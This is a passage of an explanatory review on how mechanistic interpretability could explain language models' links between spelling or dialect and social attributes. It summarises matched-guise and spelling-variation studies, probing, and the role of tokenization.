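# Using mechanistic interpretability to explain why language models link ways of writing to social attributes

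## Social meaning in language and the inside of a language model

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that explains the behaviour of neural networks by examining and altering their internal parts. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, respond to the form of a text as well as its content. A model will often rate the message "We're workin on it" as less careful than "We're working on it" and estimate a lower age for its writer, although both messages report the same fact. Researchers have documented many such associations but know much less about how a model arrives at them or what in its training created them.

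Explaining why language models link ways of writing to social attributes draws on sociolinguistics and machine learning. Sociolinguistics, the study of how language varies between people and situations, describes what a spelling or dialect can convey, while machine learning describes how a model turns the text it receives into an answer.

### What "workin" can convey

A *language variant* is one of several forms that have the same meaning, such as "working" and "workin", or "tonight" and "tonite". A *language variety* is a whole system of variants that a group or region shares, such as African American English or Standard American English. Varieties differ in many ways at once, including grammar, vocabulary, pronunciation and spelling, so it is hard to tell which difference caused a reader's reaction to a variety, but comparing a pair of variants isolates a single difference.

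A *social attribute* is a property that readers assign to a writer or a text, such as age, carefulness, formality or ethnicity. The *social meaning* of a form is the set of attributes that readers link to it. *Social Perceptions of English Spelling Variation on Twitter* (Nguyen and Rosseel, 2025) lists several links for the ending of "working" from earlier research on American speech. Listeners tend to think speakers sound more intelligent with *-ing* and Southern with *-in*, and some associate *-ing* with sounding gay.

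Which of these meanings a listener hears depends on both the speaker and the listener. In *I'll be the judge of that*, Campbell-Kibler (2008) spliced *-in* and *-ing* endings into recordings of spontaneous speech, so that the two versions of each recording differed only in those endings, and played them to 124 university students. One speaker, Elizabeth, talked in two of her recordings about groups she did not belong to. Of the listeners who heard her say *-in*, 30.0% described her as compassionate and 17.5% as condescending, and only one person chose both descriptions. Of those who heard *-ing*, 7.4% described her as compassionate and none as condescending.

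Campbell-Kibler's explanation is that listeners took Elizabeth for an accent-free speaker who would normally say *-ing*, so her *-in* stood out as deliberate informality. People who liked her could hear that informality as warmth, while people who disliked her could hear it as a lack of respect. The familiar link between *-in* and low education also depends on how listeners perceive the speaker. *The nature of sociolinguistic perception* (Campbell-Kibler, 2009), a further analysis of the same recordings, found that speakers did sound less educated or intelligent with *-in*, but mainly when listeners heard them as having no regional accent and as not working-class.

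Sociolinguists use Penelope Eckert's term *indexical field* for the full range of social meanings that a form can carry. According to Eckert (2012), a variant's meaning is underspecified until it appears within a style, alongside other choices that narrow it down. This complicates any test of a language model, because "workin" has no single correct meaning to check the model's answer against. If a model links "workin" to carelessness in a tweet, that is only one meaning in the field, and the model may or may not make the same link in a song lyric or a work email.

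Forms acquire these meanings through a historical process that linguists call *enregisterment*. Agha (2006), in *The social life of cultural value*, defines it as the process through which a set of forms becomes recognisable within a language as a distinct register. He studies Received Pronunciation, the British accent that became an emblem of status. Agha argues that such value builds up through what people do and say with the sounds, and that it can change rather than being a fixed property of them. Johnstone (2016), in *Enregisterment*, also asks who brings the process about, which forms become enregistered, and under what historical conditions.

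Nguyen and Rosseel describe two ways that individuals learn the social meaning of a linguistic form. People repeatedly encounter the form together with a kind of speaker, and they also encounter explicit comments about it, as when a teacher calls dropped g's sloppy. Both kinds of evidence occur in the web text that developers use to train language models.

### One sentence through a transformer

Almost all large language models are *transformers*, a type of neural network that repeatedly predicts the next piece of a text. A prompt might contain the tweet "We're workin on it" followed by a request to rate the writer's carefulness from 0 to 100.

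A tokenizer first splits the prompt into *tokens*, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. A common word such as "working" is usually a single token, while "workin" may be split into "work" and "in". The network receives only the tokens' identities, not their letters. Nguyen and Rosseel point out that how the tokenizer splits words may therefore affect the ratings, since it determines whether two spellings share a token.

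The model then looks up a vector, a list of numbers that in large models runs to thousands or more than ten thousand entries, for each token. This vector passes through a stack of *layers*, often several dozen, and each layer adds something to it. The vector that a model holds for a token at a given layer is the token's *hidden state*. Leaving out some rescaling steps, one layer of a standard transformer turns the hidden state h of a token into a new hidden state h′ in two steps:

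a = h + (the sum of the attention heads' outputs)

h′ = a + MLP(a)

Each part adds its result to what is already there, so researchers call the running sum passed through the layers the *residual stream*. *The Dual-Stream Transformer* (2026) describes it as a communication channel in which each attention head reads from some parts of the space of hidden states and writes to others.

*Attention heads* move information between tokens. A head computes three smaller vectors from each hidden state: a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of the current and earlier tokens, turns the matches into weights that sum to one, and adds the weighted sum of the values to the current token's hidden state. Social judgements depend on this step because the model produces its rating at the end of the prompt, many tokens after "workin", and attention is the only way information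 about "workin" can reach that position.

Some attention heads have identifiable functions. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) describes an early study of the transformer BERT in which single heads linked verbs to their direct objects, or nouns to their determiners, with more than 75% accuracy. It also describes induction heads, which continue repeated patterns. If "late" followed "workin" earlier in a text, an induction head raises the score of "late" when "workin" appears again. This requires two heads in sequence, the second using the first's output.

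The *MLP* (multilayer perceptron) in each layer processes each token's hidden state independently of the others. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) summarises research that treats MLPs as key–value memories, in which a pattern in the hidden state acts as a key that retrieves stored information. For instance, an MLP might respond to the tokens of "workin" by adding a representation of informality to the hidden state. Experiments would be needed to show whether any MLP does this.

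After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at the final position into scores. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Understanding Language Abilities in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, gives the formula

logits = W_U · LayerNorm(h)

where LayerNorm rescales the vector and W_U is a matrix with one row for every token in the vocabulary. The resulting scores are the *logits*, and a further function turns them into probabilities. If "workin" raises the logit of "40" and lowers that of "75", the model will tend to rate the writer as less careful. Applying the same formula to the hidden state of an earlier layer shows which tokens the model already favours at that depth, although the survey cautions that this locates a preference without proving that the output depends on it.

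This architecture has no built-in place for properties such as "careful writer" or "Southern", so if they play a role, training has created them as patterns in the vectors and in the weights that transform those vectors.

### Explaining behaviour from internal parts

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, starts from the gap between how a model learns, which developers choose, and what it learns, which they do not. The survey sets two criteria for a mechanistic analysis. It must deal with the model's internals, such as hidden states, heads or weights, and it must support causal claims by intervening on them. Comparing a model's ratings of "working" and "workin" meets neither criterion, but this behavioural evidence establishes that there is something to explain.

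The work usually follows a cycle of decomposition, description and validation, as described in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026). In the example, researchers would decompose the model into heads and MLPs. They would then describe a possible role for one of these components, such as a head that carries information about the dropped g to the end of the prompt. To validate that description, they would replace the head's output with the output it gives for "working" and check whether the rating recovers. Software such as TransformerLens lets researchers store, change or remove internal values while a model runs.

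Mechanistic interpretability requires access to the model's weights. Outside researchers can ask GPT-5 questions about spelling, but they cannot inspect its weights, so independent mechanistic evidence has to come mostly from models whose developers publish them.

An explanation can also be correct but incomplete. Barez and colleagues warn that an analysis may find one real causal pathway and miss others that contribute to the same behaviour. The survey of language abilities describes a further difficulty for language, which is that locating a mechanism does not show that it implements a general rule. A head that reacts to "workin" might react to dropped g's in general, to anything resembling a typing error, or to that one string, and only tests on other words can distinguish these possibilities.

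### Encoding, use and origin

The question of why a model links "workin" to carelessness can be split into three narrower questions, each of which needs a different kind of evidence. Is the cue *encoded*, meaning that the hidden states contain information about it? Does the model *use* that information when it produces the social judgement? What in *training* produced the link?

To test for encoding, researchers usually train a *probe*, a simple classifier that predicts a property from hidden states. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) does this for dimensions of social attribution that it derives from theory. The probe computes

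p(y = 1 | z) = σ(w · z + b)

Here z is the hidden state just before the model produces its judgement, y records whether the property is present, w and b are numbers that the probe learns, and σ converts the result into a probability. For its short scenarios, the study trained the probes on seven types of situation and tested them on an eighth, so that a probe could not succeed just by recognising a familiar template. It then tested separately whether changing hidden states along these dimensions shifts the model's judgements as the theory predicts.

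The separate test is necessary because models often carry information that does not show in their answers. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) examined trials on which a model had answered wrongly. In one condition, a probe on the final layer still identified the right answer with an accuracy of 0.739, 37 times chance. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) reports a similar gap for yes/no questions about cause and effect. Similarly, a probe might detect from a model's hidden states that a writer drops g's, with near-perfect accuracy, even if the carefulness rating depended on something else.

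*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) measured the difference between what a probe detects and what the model uses by breaking hidden states down into features, simpler components that can each be switched off. Switching off features that both the probe and the model relied on flipped the model's output substantially more often than switching off the same number of features that only the probe relied on, or the same number chosen at random. Much of what a probe detects may therefore not affect the model's output.

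The size of an internal difference also does not predict the size of its effects. *The Dialect Tax* (2026) compared hidden states for Standard American English texts with those for rewritten versions. Among the rewritings that kept the meaning, the African American English versions were closest to the originals in the final layer, yet they led to the lowest accuracy on the task.

If removing a pattern for informality from the hidden states eliminated the penalty for "workin", that would show that the model uses the pattern, but not how it learned the penalty. The model might have learned it because "workin" appears in hastily written posts, or because style guides and forum users complain about dropped g's. Later training on human preferences might also have strengthened it. Any of these histories could produce the same pattern, so distinguishing between them requires evidence about training,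 such as earlier snapshots of the model or a second model trained on altered text.

Evidence about training has the opposite limitation, because it doesn't show what the model computes. A search of the training text might show that "workin" occurs mostly in posts by teenagers. That would make youth a plausible link between the spelling and carelessness, but it wouldn't show that the model uses youth to connect them. Barez and colleagues note that methods for tracing behaviour to training data generally ignore internal computation and so do not count as mechanistic. They also describe a growing practice of combining the two approaches, in which researchers use internal analysis to form a hypothesis about where a behaviour came from, then search the data to check it.

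### The question as Nguyen and Rosseel posed it

Nguyen and Rosseel compared how people and language models rate tweets that differ in the spelling of one word, then asked why the models give the ratings they do. They proposed examining the models' internal mechanisms to see how they encode associations between spellings and social attributes. They also asked whether the factors that shape how people learn social meaning also shape how models learn it, and named frequency (how often a form occurs) and *salience* (how strongly it stands out, apart from how often it occurs). A related proposal is to study the indexical field by checking whether a model links a variant to as many meanings as people do, and whether the same contexts bring out the same meanings.

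Nguyen and Rosseel prefer to say that models "encode" social meaning rather than "perceive" it. People learn what "workin" conveys by living among those who say it and those who remark on it, whereas a model's association comes from statistical patterns in text and from the optimisation that fitted the model to them. Nguyen and Rosseel therefore argue that a model's rating should not count as equivalent to a human social judgement, even when it matches the rating people give.

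They use "encode" more broadly than interpretability researchers usually do. They apply it to the whole association between a spelling and an attribute, which they infer from ratings. In a probing study, a model encodes whatever a classifier can recover from its hidden states, so it can encode the missing g in "workin" without attaching any social meaning to it.

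## The associations that need explaining

Before researchers can explain a behaviour from a model's internal parts, they have to describe it precisely. They have done so for whole language varieties and for changes to the spelling of a single word, and in both cases they found that models link written form to social attributes. The size of a link, and sometimes its direction, depends on the model, the task and how the prompt presents the texts.

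### Matched guise probing

Since the 1960s, linguists have used the matched guise technique to study attitudes to speech. They play people recordings in two languages or dialects and ask them to describe each speaker. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) adapted the technique to language models and called it *matched guise probing*. Despite its name, the method uses only a model's outputs and doesn't involve training a probe.

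Hofmann and colleagues started with 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation into Standard American English. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up", and its translation begins "I am so happy when I wake up". They put each version into the same prompt, such as "a person who says … tends to be", and recorded the probability the model gave to adjectives such as "lazy" as the next word. The prompt mentioned neither race nor dialect. They repeated this with several prompts because small changes in wording can shift these probabilities unpredictably.

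The preprint of the study, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024), defines the score for an adjective x as

q(x; v, θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ log [ p(x | v(aᵢ); θ) / p(x | v(sᵢ); θ) ]

Here θ is the model, v is the prompt, aᵢ and sᵢ are the African American English and Standard American English versions of the i-th text, and n is the number of pairs. The score is the mean log ratio of the adjective's probability after the two versions. If "lazy" had a probability of 0.002 after an African American English tweet and 0.001 after its Standard American English translation, that pair's log ratio would be log 2, or about 0.69. A positive score means the model links the adjective more strongly with African American English. Taking a ratio removes the effect of an adjective's overall frequency, so scores for rare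 and common adjectives are comparable.

### Traits, jobs and verdicts

To compare the models with people, Hofmann and colleagues took their adjectives from the Princeton Trilogy, a series of studies that began in 1933, in which Americans chose the five adjectives they thought best described an ethnic group. They tested 12 versions of GPT2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT3.5 and GPT4, which date from 2019 to 2023. In GPT2, RoBERTa and T5, the adjectives with the strongest links to African American English were "dirty", "stupid", "rude", "ignorant" and "lazy". GPT4's were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". The models' rankings agreed most with the stereotypes Americans reported in 1933 and least with those from 2012. The models' associations were also more negative than the 1933 answers, which included "musical" and "religious".

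The results changed when the prompts named a race instead of quoting a tweet. GPT4 then linked Black people with "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". Hofmann and colleagues call stereotypes *overt* when a racial label brings them out and *covert* when dialect does. The gap between overt and covert stereotypes was widest in GPT3.5 and GPT4, the two models trained with human feedback.

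The same method can score occupations instead of adjectives. The average score across 84 occupations was slightly negative (−0.046), so on average the models were a little less likely to link a speaker of African American English with a job. Psychologist, professor and economist had some of the lowest scores, and cook, soldier and guard had some of the highest. More prestigious jobs tended to have lower scores, but this relationship accounted for only about 19% of the variation in prestige. In the preprint, the relationship was not statistically significant for GPT3.5 alone.

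For criminal judgements, the prompt presented a tweet as the defendant's statement and gave no other evidence. The models favoured conviction for 68.7% of the African American English texts and 62.1% of the Standard American English ones. When the prompt said the defendant had committed first-degree murder, they favoured a death sentence for 27.7% and 22.8% respectively. These figures combine the translated pairs with a second set of unrelated tweets, which differ in topic as well as dialect. For the translated pairs alone, the gap was wider for convictions (67.6% against 59.1%) and narrower for death sentences (27.3% against 24.3%). Two small models, T5 base and RoBERTa base, favoured death sentences less often for African American English than for Standard American English. The results come from one generation of models and an artificial task, but they show that dialect alone could change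 a model's decisions about speakers as well as its descriptions of them.

### Dialect features and random errors

A simple explanation for these results could be that models respond negatively to any nonstandard text. Hofmann and colleagues tested this by measuring *stereotype strength*, the average score of the adjectives from the 1933 stereotype minus the average score of the other adjectives. A value of zero means that the stereotype adjectives score no higher on average than the others.

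They first measured eight features of African American English one at a time in GPT2, RoBERTa and T5, using short phrases. All eight had a positive stereotype strength, ranging from 0.013 for a missing verb ending ("she sing") to 0.111 for "be" as a marker of habit ("she be drinking"). Spelling *-ing* as *-in*, as in "chattin", scored 0.049, so a dropped g can evoke part of a racial stereotype in these models without other signs of dialect. In a separate test, sentences with at least three features evoked the stereotype more than twice as strongly as sentences with one.

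The comparison texts produced weaker effects. Stories in African American English had a stereotype strength of 0.029. The same stories scored 0.015 in Appalachian English and 0.006 in Indian English, and the Indian English score was not significantly different from zero. An invented error, "he am going", had no effect in the expected direction. Tweets with random changes to their words and letters scored 0.048, about half the 0.097 of real African American English tweets, even though the random changes were much harder for the models to predict.

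The result for random changes is consistent with some general reaction to non-standard text. Hofmann and colleagues point out that random edits sometimes reproduce real dialect features, such as a missing "is" or a final *-in*, which may explain part of the effect. In GPT2, though, the randomly edited text still evoked the stereotypes about two-thirds as strongly as the real tweets did. A general reaction may contribute to the association, but it cannot explain why different kinds of non-standard text have such different effects.

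### Naming a dialect and writing in it

*Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann and colleagues, 2025) looked for similar associations in German and in newer models. The researchers paired 350 Wikipedia texts in seven German dialects, including Bavarian and Low German, with standard German translations. They then tested ten models on six traits that earlier research had found people associate with dialect speakers: careless, closed-minded, friendly, rural, temperamental and uneducated.

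In an association task, the model saw a sample from each of two writers and assigned every adjective in a list to one of them. The bias score for a trait was

bias = (share of the dialect writer's adjectives that fit the trait) + (share of the standard writer's adjectives that fit its opposite) − 1

A model scores 1 if it assigns every "uneducated" word to the dialect writer and every "educated" word to the other writer, as GPT-5 Mini did. A score of 0 means there is no systematic link, and −1 means a complete reversal.

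In a decision task, the model wrote a short profile of each writer and then made a recommendation, such as which writer should apply for work as a psychiatrist and which as a farmworker. Again, nearly all the results showed significant bias. But the two tasks gave opposite results for friendliness. People tend to hear German dialects as friendlier than the standard, and the models' decisions followed that pattern, for example by matching the dialect writer with a "chatty" co-worker. In the association task, 9 of the 14 significant results linked the dialect writer with unfriendliness. Perhaps a list of adjectives leads a model to sort words into good and bad, which would put "unfriendly" on the same side as "uneducated". If so, the two tasks would depend on different internal associations, and an explanation of one would not apply to the other.

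Bui and colleagues also compared prompts that quoted a text in a dialect with prompts that said the writer used the dialect. Naming the dialect usually produced more bias. Of the significant differences between the two conditions, 70% went in that direction in the association task and 88% in the decision task. Bui and colleagues contrast this with Hofmann and colleagues' finding that explicit labels produce less bias, but the labels in that earlier study named a race rather than a dialect. A model could easily respond positively to one label and negatively to the other.

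The comparison also raises the question of how a model gets from text to judgement. It might first classify a passage as Bavarian and then apply what it associates with Bavarian speakers, or it might link particular spellings and words directly to an attribute. Naming a dialect has a strong effect, which shows that models have the associations needed for the first route. Bui and colleagues suspect that models use this route, partly because dialect texts generally produced more bias than standard texts with random errors, but they say that identifying the source of the bias requires deeper analysis.

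### One changed word

To isolate a single difference, Nguyen and Rosseel changed only one word in each message. They wrote 70 pairs of short, neutral tweets, based on common phrases in a collection of tweets from the London area. For each of seven types of spelling variation they chose five words, and for each word they wrote two tweets. The types were:

- g-dropping ("workin")
- lengthening that reflects speech ("baaaad")
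- lengthening that only affects spelling ("funnnn")
- vowel omission ("wknd")
- number substitution ("2morrow")
- letter swaps ("certianly")
- keyboard errors ("shpuld")

The human ratings came from 217 native English speakers born in the United Kingdom. They saw the two versions of a tweet together and rated how formal each tweet was and how careful its writer seemed, both from 0 to 100, or estimated the writer's age. Twelve models, including GPT-5, Claude-4.5-sonnet and several with public weights, received nearly the same instructions.

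The researchers underlined the target word for people and marked it with tags for models. Sociolinguists call this an *open guise* design. It ensures that ratings reflect the intended word, but it doesn't show how strongly "workin" would affect a model's response in ordinary text. In matched guise probing, by contrast, nothing in the prompt draws attention to the language.

Unconventional spellings lowered people's average ratings of formality from 66.2 to 22.0 and of carefulness from 74.8 to 32.8, and lowered their average age estimate from 33.3 years to 22.4. To compare the models with people, Nguyen and Rosseel averaged the ratings for each tweet and calculated Spearman correlations, which measure how similarly two sets of scores rank the same items. When GPT-5 saw the two versions of a tweet together, as people had, the correlation between its ratings and theirs averaged 0.845 across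 the three attributes.

### Why difference scores matter

That high correlation is less informative than it looks. Nguyen and Rosseel built a baseline that used only whether a tweet's spelling was conventional. It randomly rated each unconventional tweet 0 or 1 and each conventional tweet 99 or 100. Its ratings still had a correlation of 0.717 with the human ratings, because people rate conventional tweets much higher than unconventional ones. Separating the two groups is therefore enough to reproduce most of the ranking.

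A stricter test uses *difference scores*, the rating of the conventional version of a text minus the rating of the unconventional version. People rated the formality of "See you tomorrow" at 71.2 on average and "See you 2morrow" at 10.7, a difference of 60.5. They rated "It will certainly help" at 75.8 and "It will certianly help" at 34.8, a difference of 41.0. Subtraction removes much of the influence of a tweet's content and leaves the effect of the spelling. To match the human difference scores, a model has to get the relative size of that effect right for each pair.

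On difference scores, GPT-5's correlation fell to 0.524 and the baseline's to −0.059. This gap is the best evidence that GPT-5's ratings reflect more than whether the spelling is standard.

A second control replaced each unconventional spelling with a *pseudoword*, a made-up word that looks like English. For example, "doin" might become "biing" or "baing". If the models were only reacting to an unfamiliar form, the pseudowords should have had as strong an effect as the real variants.

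| Source of the ratings | Correlation with people, raw ratings | Correlation with people, difference scores |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.845 | 0.524 |
| GPT-5 with pseudowords | 0.796 | −0.012 |
| Llama3-8b | 0.761 | 0.277 |
| Llama3-8b with pseudowords | 0.683 | 0.059 |
| Gemma2-9b | 0.762 | 0.211 |
| Gemma2-9b with pseudowords | 0.757 | 0.027 |
| Baseline (conventional or not) | 0.717 | −0.059 |

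With pseudowords, the raw correlations stayed high, but the correlations for difference scores almost disappeared. The size of a model's response therefore depends on the particular variant. The control is imperfect because a pseudoword changes the sentence's meaning as well as its form. Unfamiliarity with the real variants is still an unlikely explanation, since most of the models gave the correct standard spelling for all of them.

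It isn't clear how high a correlation on difference scores should be, because people also disagree about them. Each participant's difference scores correlated with the average of the other participants' at only 0.394 for formality, 0.416 for carefulness and 0.253 for age. These figures are not directly comparable with GPT-5's 0.524, which is a correlation between averages, because averages contain less noise than individual ratings.

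### Typos and number spellings

The average difference scores for each type of spelling provide the clearest target for an internal explanation. A larger score means that the unconventional spelling lowered the rating more.

| Type of spelling | People: formality | People: carefulness | GPT-5: formality | GPT-5: carefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter swap ("certianly") | 29.7 | 50.1 | 33.2 | 72.0 |
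| Keyboard error ("shpuld") | 36.1 | 57.5 | 31.4 | 72.7 |
| Number substitution ("2morrow") | 55.6 | 34.4 | 48.8 | 61.8 |
| G-dropping ("workin") | 47.5 | 41.0 | 42.4 | 53.1 |
| Lengthening, speech ("baaaad") | 46.6 | 32.2 | 37.7 | 55.0 |
| Lengthening, spelling ("funnnn") | 45.3 | 36.6 | 40.1 | 59.5 |
| Vowel omission ("wknd") | 48.8 | 42.5 | 35.8 | 60.2 |

For people, typos lower perceived carefulness more than perceived formality, and number spellings such as "2morrow" do the reverse. This is intuitive, because "certianly" looks like a mistake the writer didn't catch, while "2morrow" looks deliberate.

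A mechanism that only detected non-standard spelling could not produce this pattern. Suppose that a model had a single internal signal s for how far a word departs from the standard, and that a stronger signal always lowered both ratings more:

formality difference = f(s)

carefulness difference = g(s)

where f and g both increase with s. Any spelling that lowered formality more than another would then have to lower carefulness more as well. But number substitution lowers formality more than a letter swap does, and lowers carefulness less. This is true of both people and GPT-5, so no single signal of this kind can account for either.

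The model needs further information to distinguish the types. It might represent whether a spelling looks deliberate and combine that with a signal for non-standard form. Or it might have learned separate associations for "2morrow" and "certianly" without any general representation of intention. The ratings fit both possibilities, but researchers should find different mechanisms inside the model depending on which is true.

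GPT-5's ratings also differ from people's in ways that an explanation of GPT-5 should account for. It lowered its ratings of carefulness more than those of formality for every type, including number substitution, so it reproduces the contrast between types in people's ratings but not the reversal. Typos lowered people's age estimates by about 7.6 years and the other types lowered them by 11.7 to 12.9 years, whereas GPT-5 lowered its estimates by 10 to 13 years for every type.

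Because GPT-5's weights are not public, outside researchers need another model that behaves similarly. Small models are easier to analyse but may not show the pattern. In Gemma2-9b, keyboard errors lowered formality by 45.9 points, almost as much as number substitution (47.9), and Nguyen and Rosseel found no clear separation between typos and deliberate spellings. DeepSeek-V3.1, a much larger model with public weights, had the highest correlation on difference scores of all 12 models, at 0.579. It is a better candidate, provided it also shows the contrast between typos and deliberate spellings.

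Ratings of the same tweet also varied more between people than between repeated answers from GPT-5. For formality, the average standard deviation was 17.4 points for people and 6.7 points for GPT-5. Most of GPT-5's formality and carefulness ratings were multiples of five, so a rating of "40" may partly reflect a preference for round numbers that is unrelated to spelling.

### One text or two

All the correlations in the table above come from prompts that contained both versions of a tweet. When GPT-5 rated each tweet in a separate prompt, the correlation between its difference scores and people's was only 0.166. For Llama3-70b, the correlation fell from 0.480 to 0.035. The differences also shrank. Claude-4.5-sonnet lowered its carefulness rating for an unconventional spelling by an average of 40.5 points when it saw both tweets together and by 19.2 points when it saw them separately.

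In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect for African American English. They used the same 2,019 pairs of tweets as Hofmann and colleagues, but asked three models to rate each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence, rudeness and articulation. They measured the bias for each trait with Cohen's d, the mean difference between the paired ratings divided by the standard deviation of those differences, which shows how consistently a model favours one dialect.

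When the models rated tweets separately, they scored Standard American English higher on positive traits and African American English higher on negative traits. Many of these effects were small or moderate. Showing the two versions side by side increased most of them, and DeepSeek-V3's values of d rose by 52% on average. The effect did not appear consistently in other versions of LLaMA. Side-by-side comparison matters in practice because an employer might use a model to rank several applicants at once.

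Kondapally and colleagues also tried naming the dialects. When the tweets appeared side by side, this increased the bias of DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.0-mini, in line with the German results. With the tweets shown separately, naming the dialect reduced bias, measured the same way, in DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA-3.1-8B. The effect of naming a dialect therefore depends on whether the model can compare the tweets.

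The two kinds of prompt may also involve different mechanisms. When the prompt contains both tweets, attention heads can compare "workin" with "working" directly, but when it contains only one, the model has to rely on what it learned in training about how people usually write the word. Researchers may find it easier to trace the effect of a spelling in single tweets, but the behaviour they explain will be weaker and less like human judgement.

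### Indirect tests and implicit attitudes

Psychologists distinguish explicit attitudes, which people form through deliberate thought, from implicit ones, which arise automatically. Researchers studying language models have borrowed these terms. Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal*, examined whether the distinction makes sense for a model. Straattaal ("street language") is a variety of Dutch that developed in multicultural cities and includes words from languages such as Sranan, the source of "doekoe" (money).

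Eighty-three Dutch speakers took an Implicit Association Test, which measures implicit attitudes. They used two keys to sort Straattaal words, standard Dutch words and personal names as fast as they could. People respond faster when categories they associate share a key. The average score was 0.99 on a scale from −2 to 2, which indicates a strong association between Straattaal and names that suggest a migration background. In a separate task, the participants rated this association directly, and their ratings for Straattaal and standard Dutch differed by an average of 45 points out of 100.

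Seven models did the same rating task and, in place of the timed test, a word association test in which they assigned each word in a list to one of two names. All seven linked Straattaal with migration-background names, but their bias scores, on a scale from −1 to 1, ranged from 0.05 for Qwen3-30B to 0.87 for Claude-4.5-sonnet. The direct ratings repeated the pattern that Nguyen and Rosseel had found for spelling. Oldenhof and colleagues found that the models' ratings of each variety correlated with human ratings at 0.37 to 0.94, while the differences between their ratings of the two varieties correlated with the human differences at −0.54 to 0.71.

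Other researchers had used the word association test to measure implicit bias in models. To find out what it measures in people, Oldenhof and colleagues gave a version of it to 40 Dutch speakers. In 100 of the 160 completed tests, the participant assigned every Straattaal word to the migration-background name and every standard word to the other name. Such uniform answers suggest that people noticed the two categories and deliberately applied a rule, even though the test is indirect and never asks for an opinion about Straattaal.

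People's scores on the timed test correlated only weakly with their direct ratings (0.19, not statistically significant), while the correlation between the models' word association scores and direct ratings was 0.58. These figures are not equivalent, since the first compares individual people and the second compares models under different instructions. Oldenhof and colleagues suggest that a model may lack separate automatic and deliberate processes, and that the two tests may draw on the same learned associations in different ways.

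Their caution also applies to the "covert" stereotypes in Hofmann and colleagues' study. "Covert" means that the prompt contains text in a dialect but does not mention race. The outputs cannot show whether a dialect and a racial label activate the same representations, or whether the model infers a speaker's race from the dialect at all.

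## What tokens and hidden states reveal about a writer's language

The tokenizer is the first part of a language model that treats "workin" differently from "working". It often splits an unconventional spelling into more pieces than the conventional one, and this splitting might cause the model to link the spelling to social attributes. If it doesn't, the cause must lie in what the model does with the pieces, and researchers can look for evidence of that in the hidden states.

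### Where the splits come from

Most recent language models use a tokenizer based on *byte-pair encoding*. The algorithm starts with single bytes and repeatedly merges pairs that often appear next to each other in a sample of text, until its vocabulary reaches a chosen size. Common words therefore become single tokens, while rarer words are split into several. In an example from *The Dialect Tax*, "building" is one token, but "buildin'" becomes "build", "in" and an apostrophe.

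The splits depend on choices that have little to do with social meaning. In *Tokenization is Sensitive to Language Variation*, Wegmann, Nguyen and Jurgens (2025) compared tokenizers they had built from different samples of text. The one built from Twitter had a single token for "lmao", while those built from Wikipedia and from medical abstracts split it into three. The misspelling "teh" was one token in a vocabulary of 64,000 but two in a vocabulary of 32,000. Some tokenizers, including those of GPT-2 and Llama 3, also separate letters from digits before they merge anything, so "b4" can never be a single token for them, however often people write it, and the same must be true of "2morrow".

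*The Dialect Tax* measured the effect on a whole language variety by comparing tweets in African American English with versions that people had rewritten in Standard American English. Across seven tokenizers, including those of GPT-5, Gemma 3 and Llama 3, the African American English versions used an average of about seven more tokens per 100 words.

A second comparison used a program that rewrites Standard American English by rule into five other varieties. Appalachian English, African American English and Chicano English needed more tokens than the original texts, though the increase for African American English was small. Indian English and Singaporean English needed fewer. The ranking of the varieties was the same for all three tokenization methods in the study.

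### Splitting as a rival explanation

Earlier results make it unlikely that splitting is the main source of the associations. Habitual "be" evoked the racial stereotype most strongly of the eight features of African American English that Hofmann and colleagues tested. Their example, "she be drinking", contains only common words, which tokenizers normally keep whole. Dropped g's tend to cause splits, but they had less than half the effect. Appalachian English required the most tokens in *The Dialect Tax*, yet it evoked the stereotype less than African American English did. The two studies used different texts, so this last comparison is only approximate.

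The ratings of single spellings support the same conclusion. A tokenizer will usually split both "certianly" and "2morrow", so a count of extra tokens could not by itself produce the contrast between typos and number spellings. The specific tokens could, since a model may learn one association for a digit followed by "morrow" and another for the fragments of a misspelt adverb. But the tokens would only carry the cue to the model, which would still have to learn the association in training.

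*The Dialect Tax* tested the role of splitting more directly by making nine models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families read text one character at a time, so that "building" and "buildin'" were both split into single characters. The models' weights and vocabularies stayed the same. The models then answered questions about mathematics, logic, algorithms and planning, each written in both African American English and Standard American English.

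With character input, the gap between the models' accuracy on African American English and their higher accuracy on the other version widened in five models and narrowed in four, with no significant change overall. The gap should have closed if splitting at the input had caused it. The models also remained less certain about what came next in African American English. Their average entropy, which is higher when a model spreads its probability over more possible next tokens, was higher for the African American English version in 93.0% of pairs with either kind of input. *The Dialect Tax* is inconsistent about the size of this difference. It reports in its introduction that character input narrowed the difference, but in its detailed results that there was no consistent change.

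This is good evidence against splitting at the input as the cause of the accuracy gap, but it doesn't show whether splitting affects social judgements, because the models were solving problems, not describing writers. Repeating matched guise probing with character input would be a simple way to test that. The models were also trained on ordinary tokens, so splitting could have influenced their weights even if it no longer mattered after training. *The Dialect Tax* examines training separately, through gradients and reward models.

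Wegmann and colleagues varied the tokenizer by training a small BERT model of 110 million parameters from scratch with each one. They then tested the models on two kinds of task. Some tasks, such as judging whether two questions are duplicates, depend on meaning, so the model should ignore spelling and dialect. Others, such as deciding whether two texts have the same author, depend partly on form.

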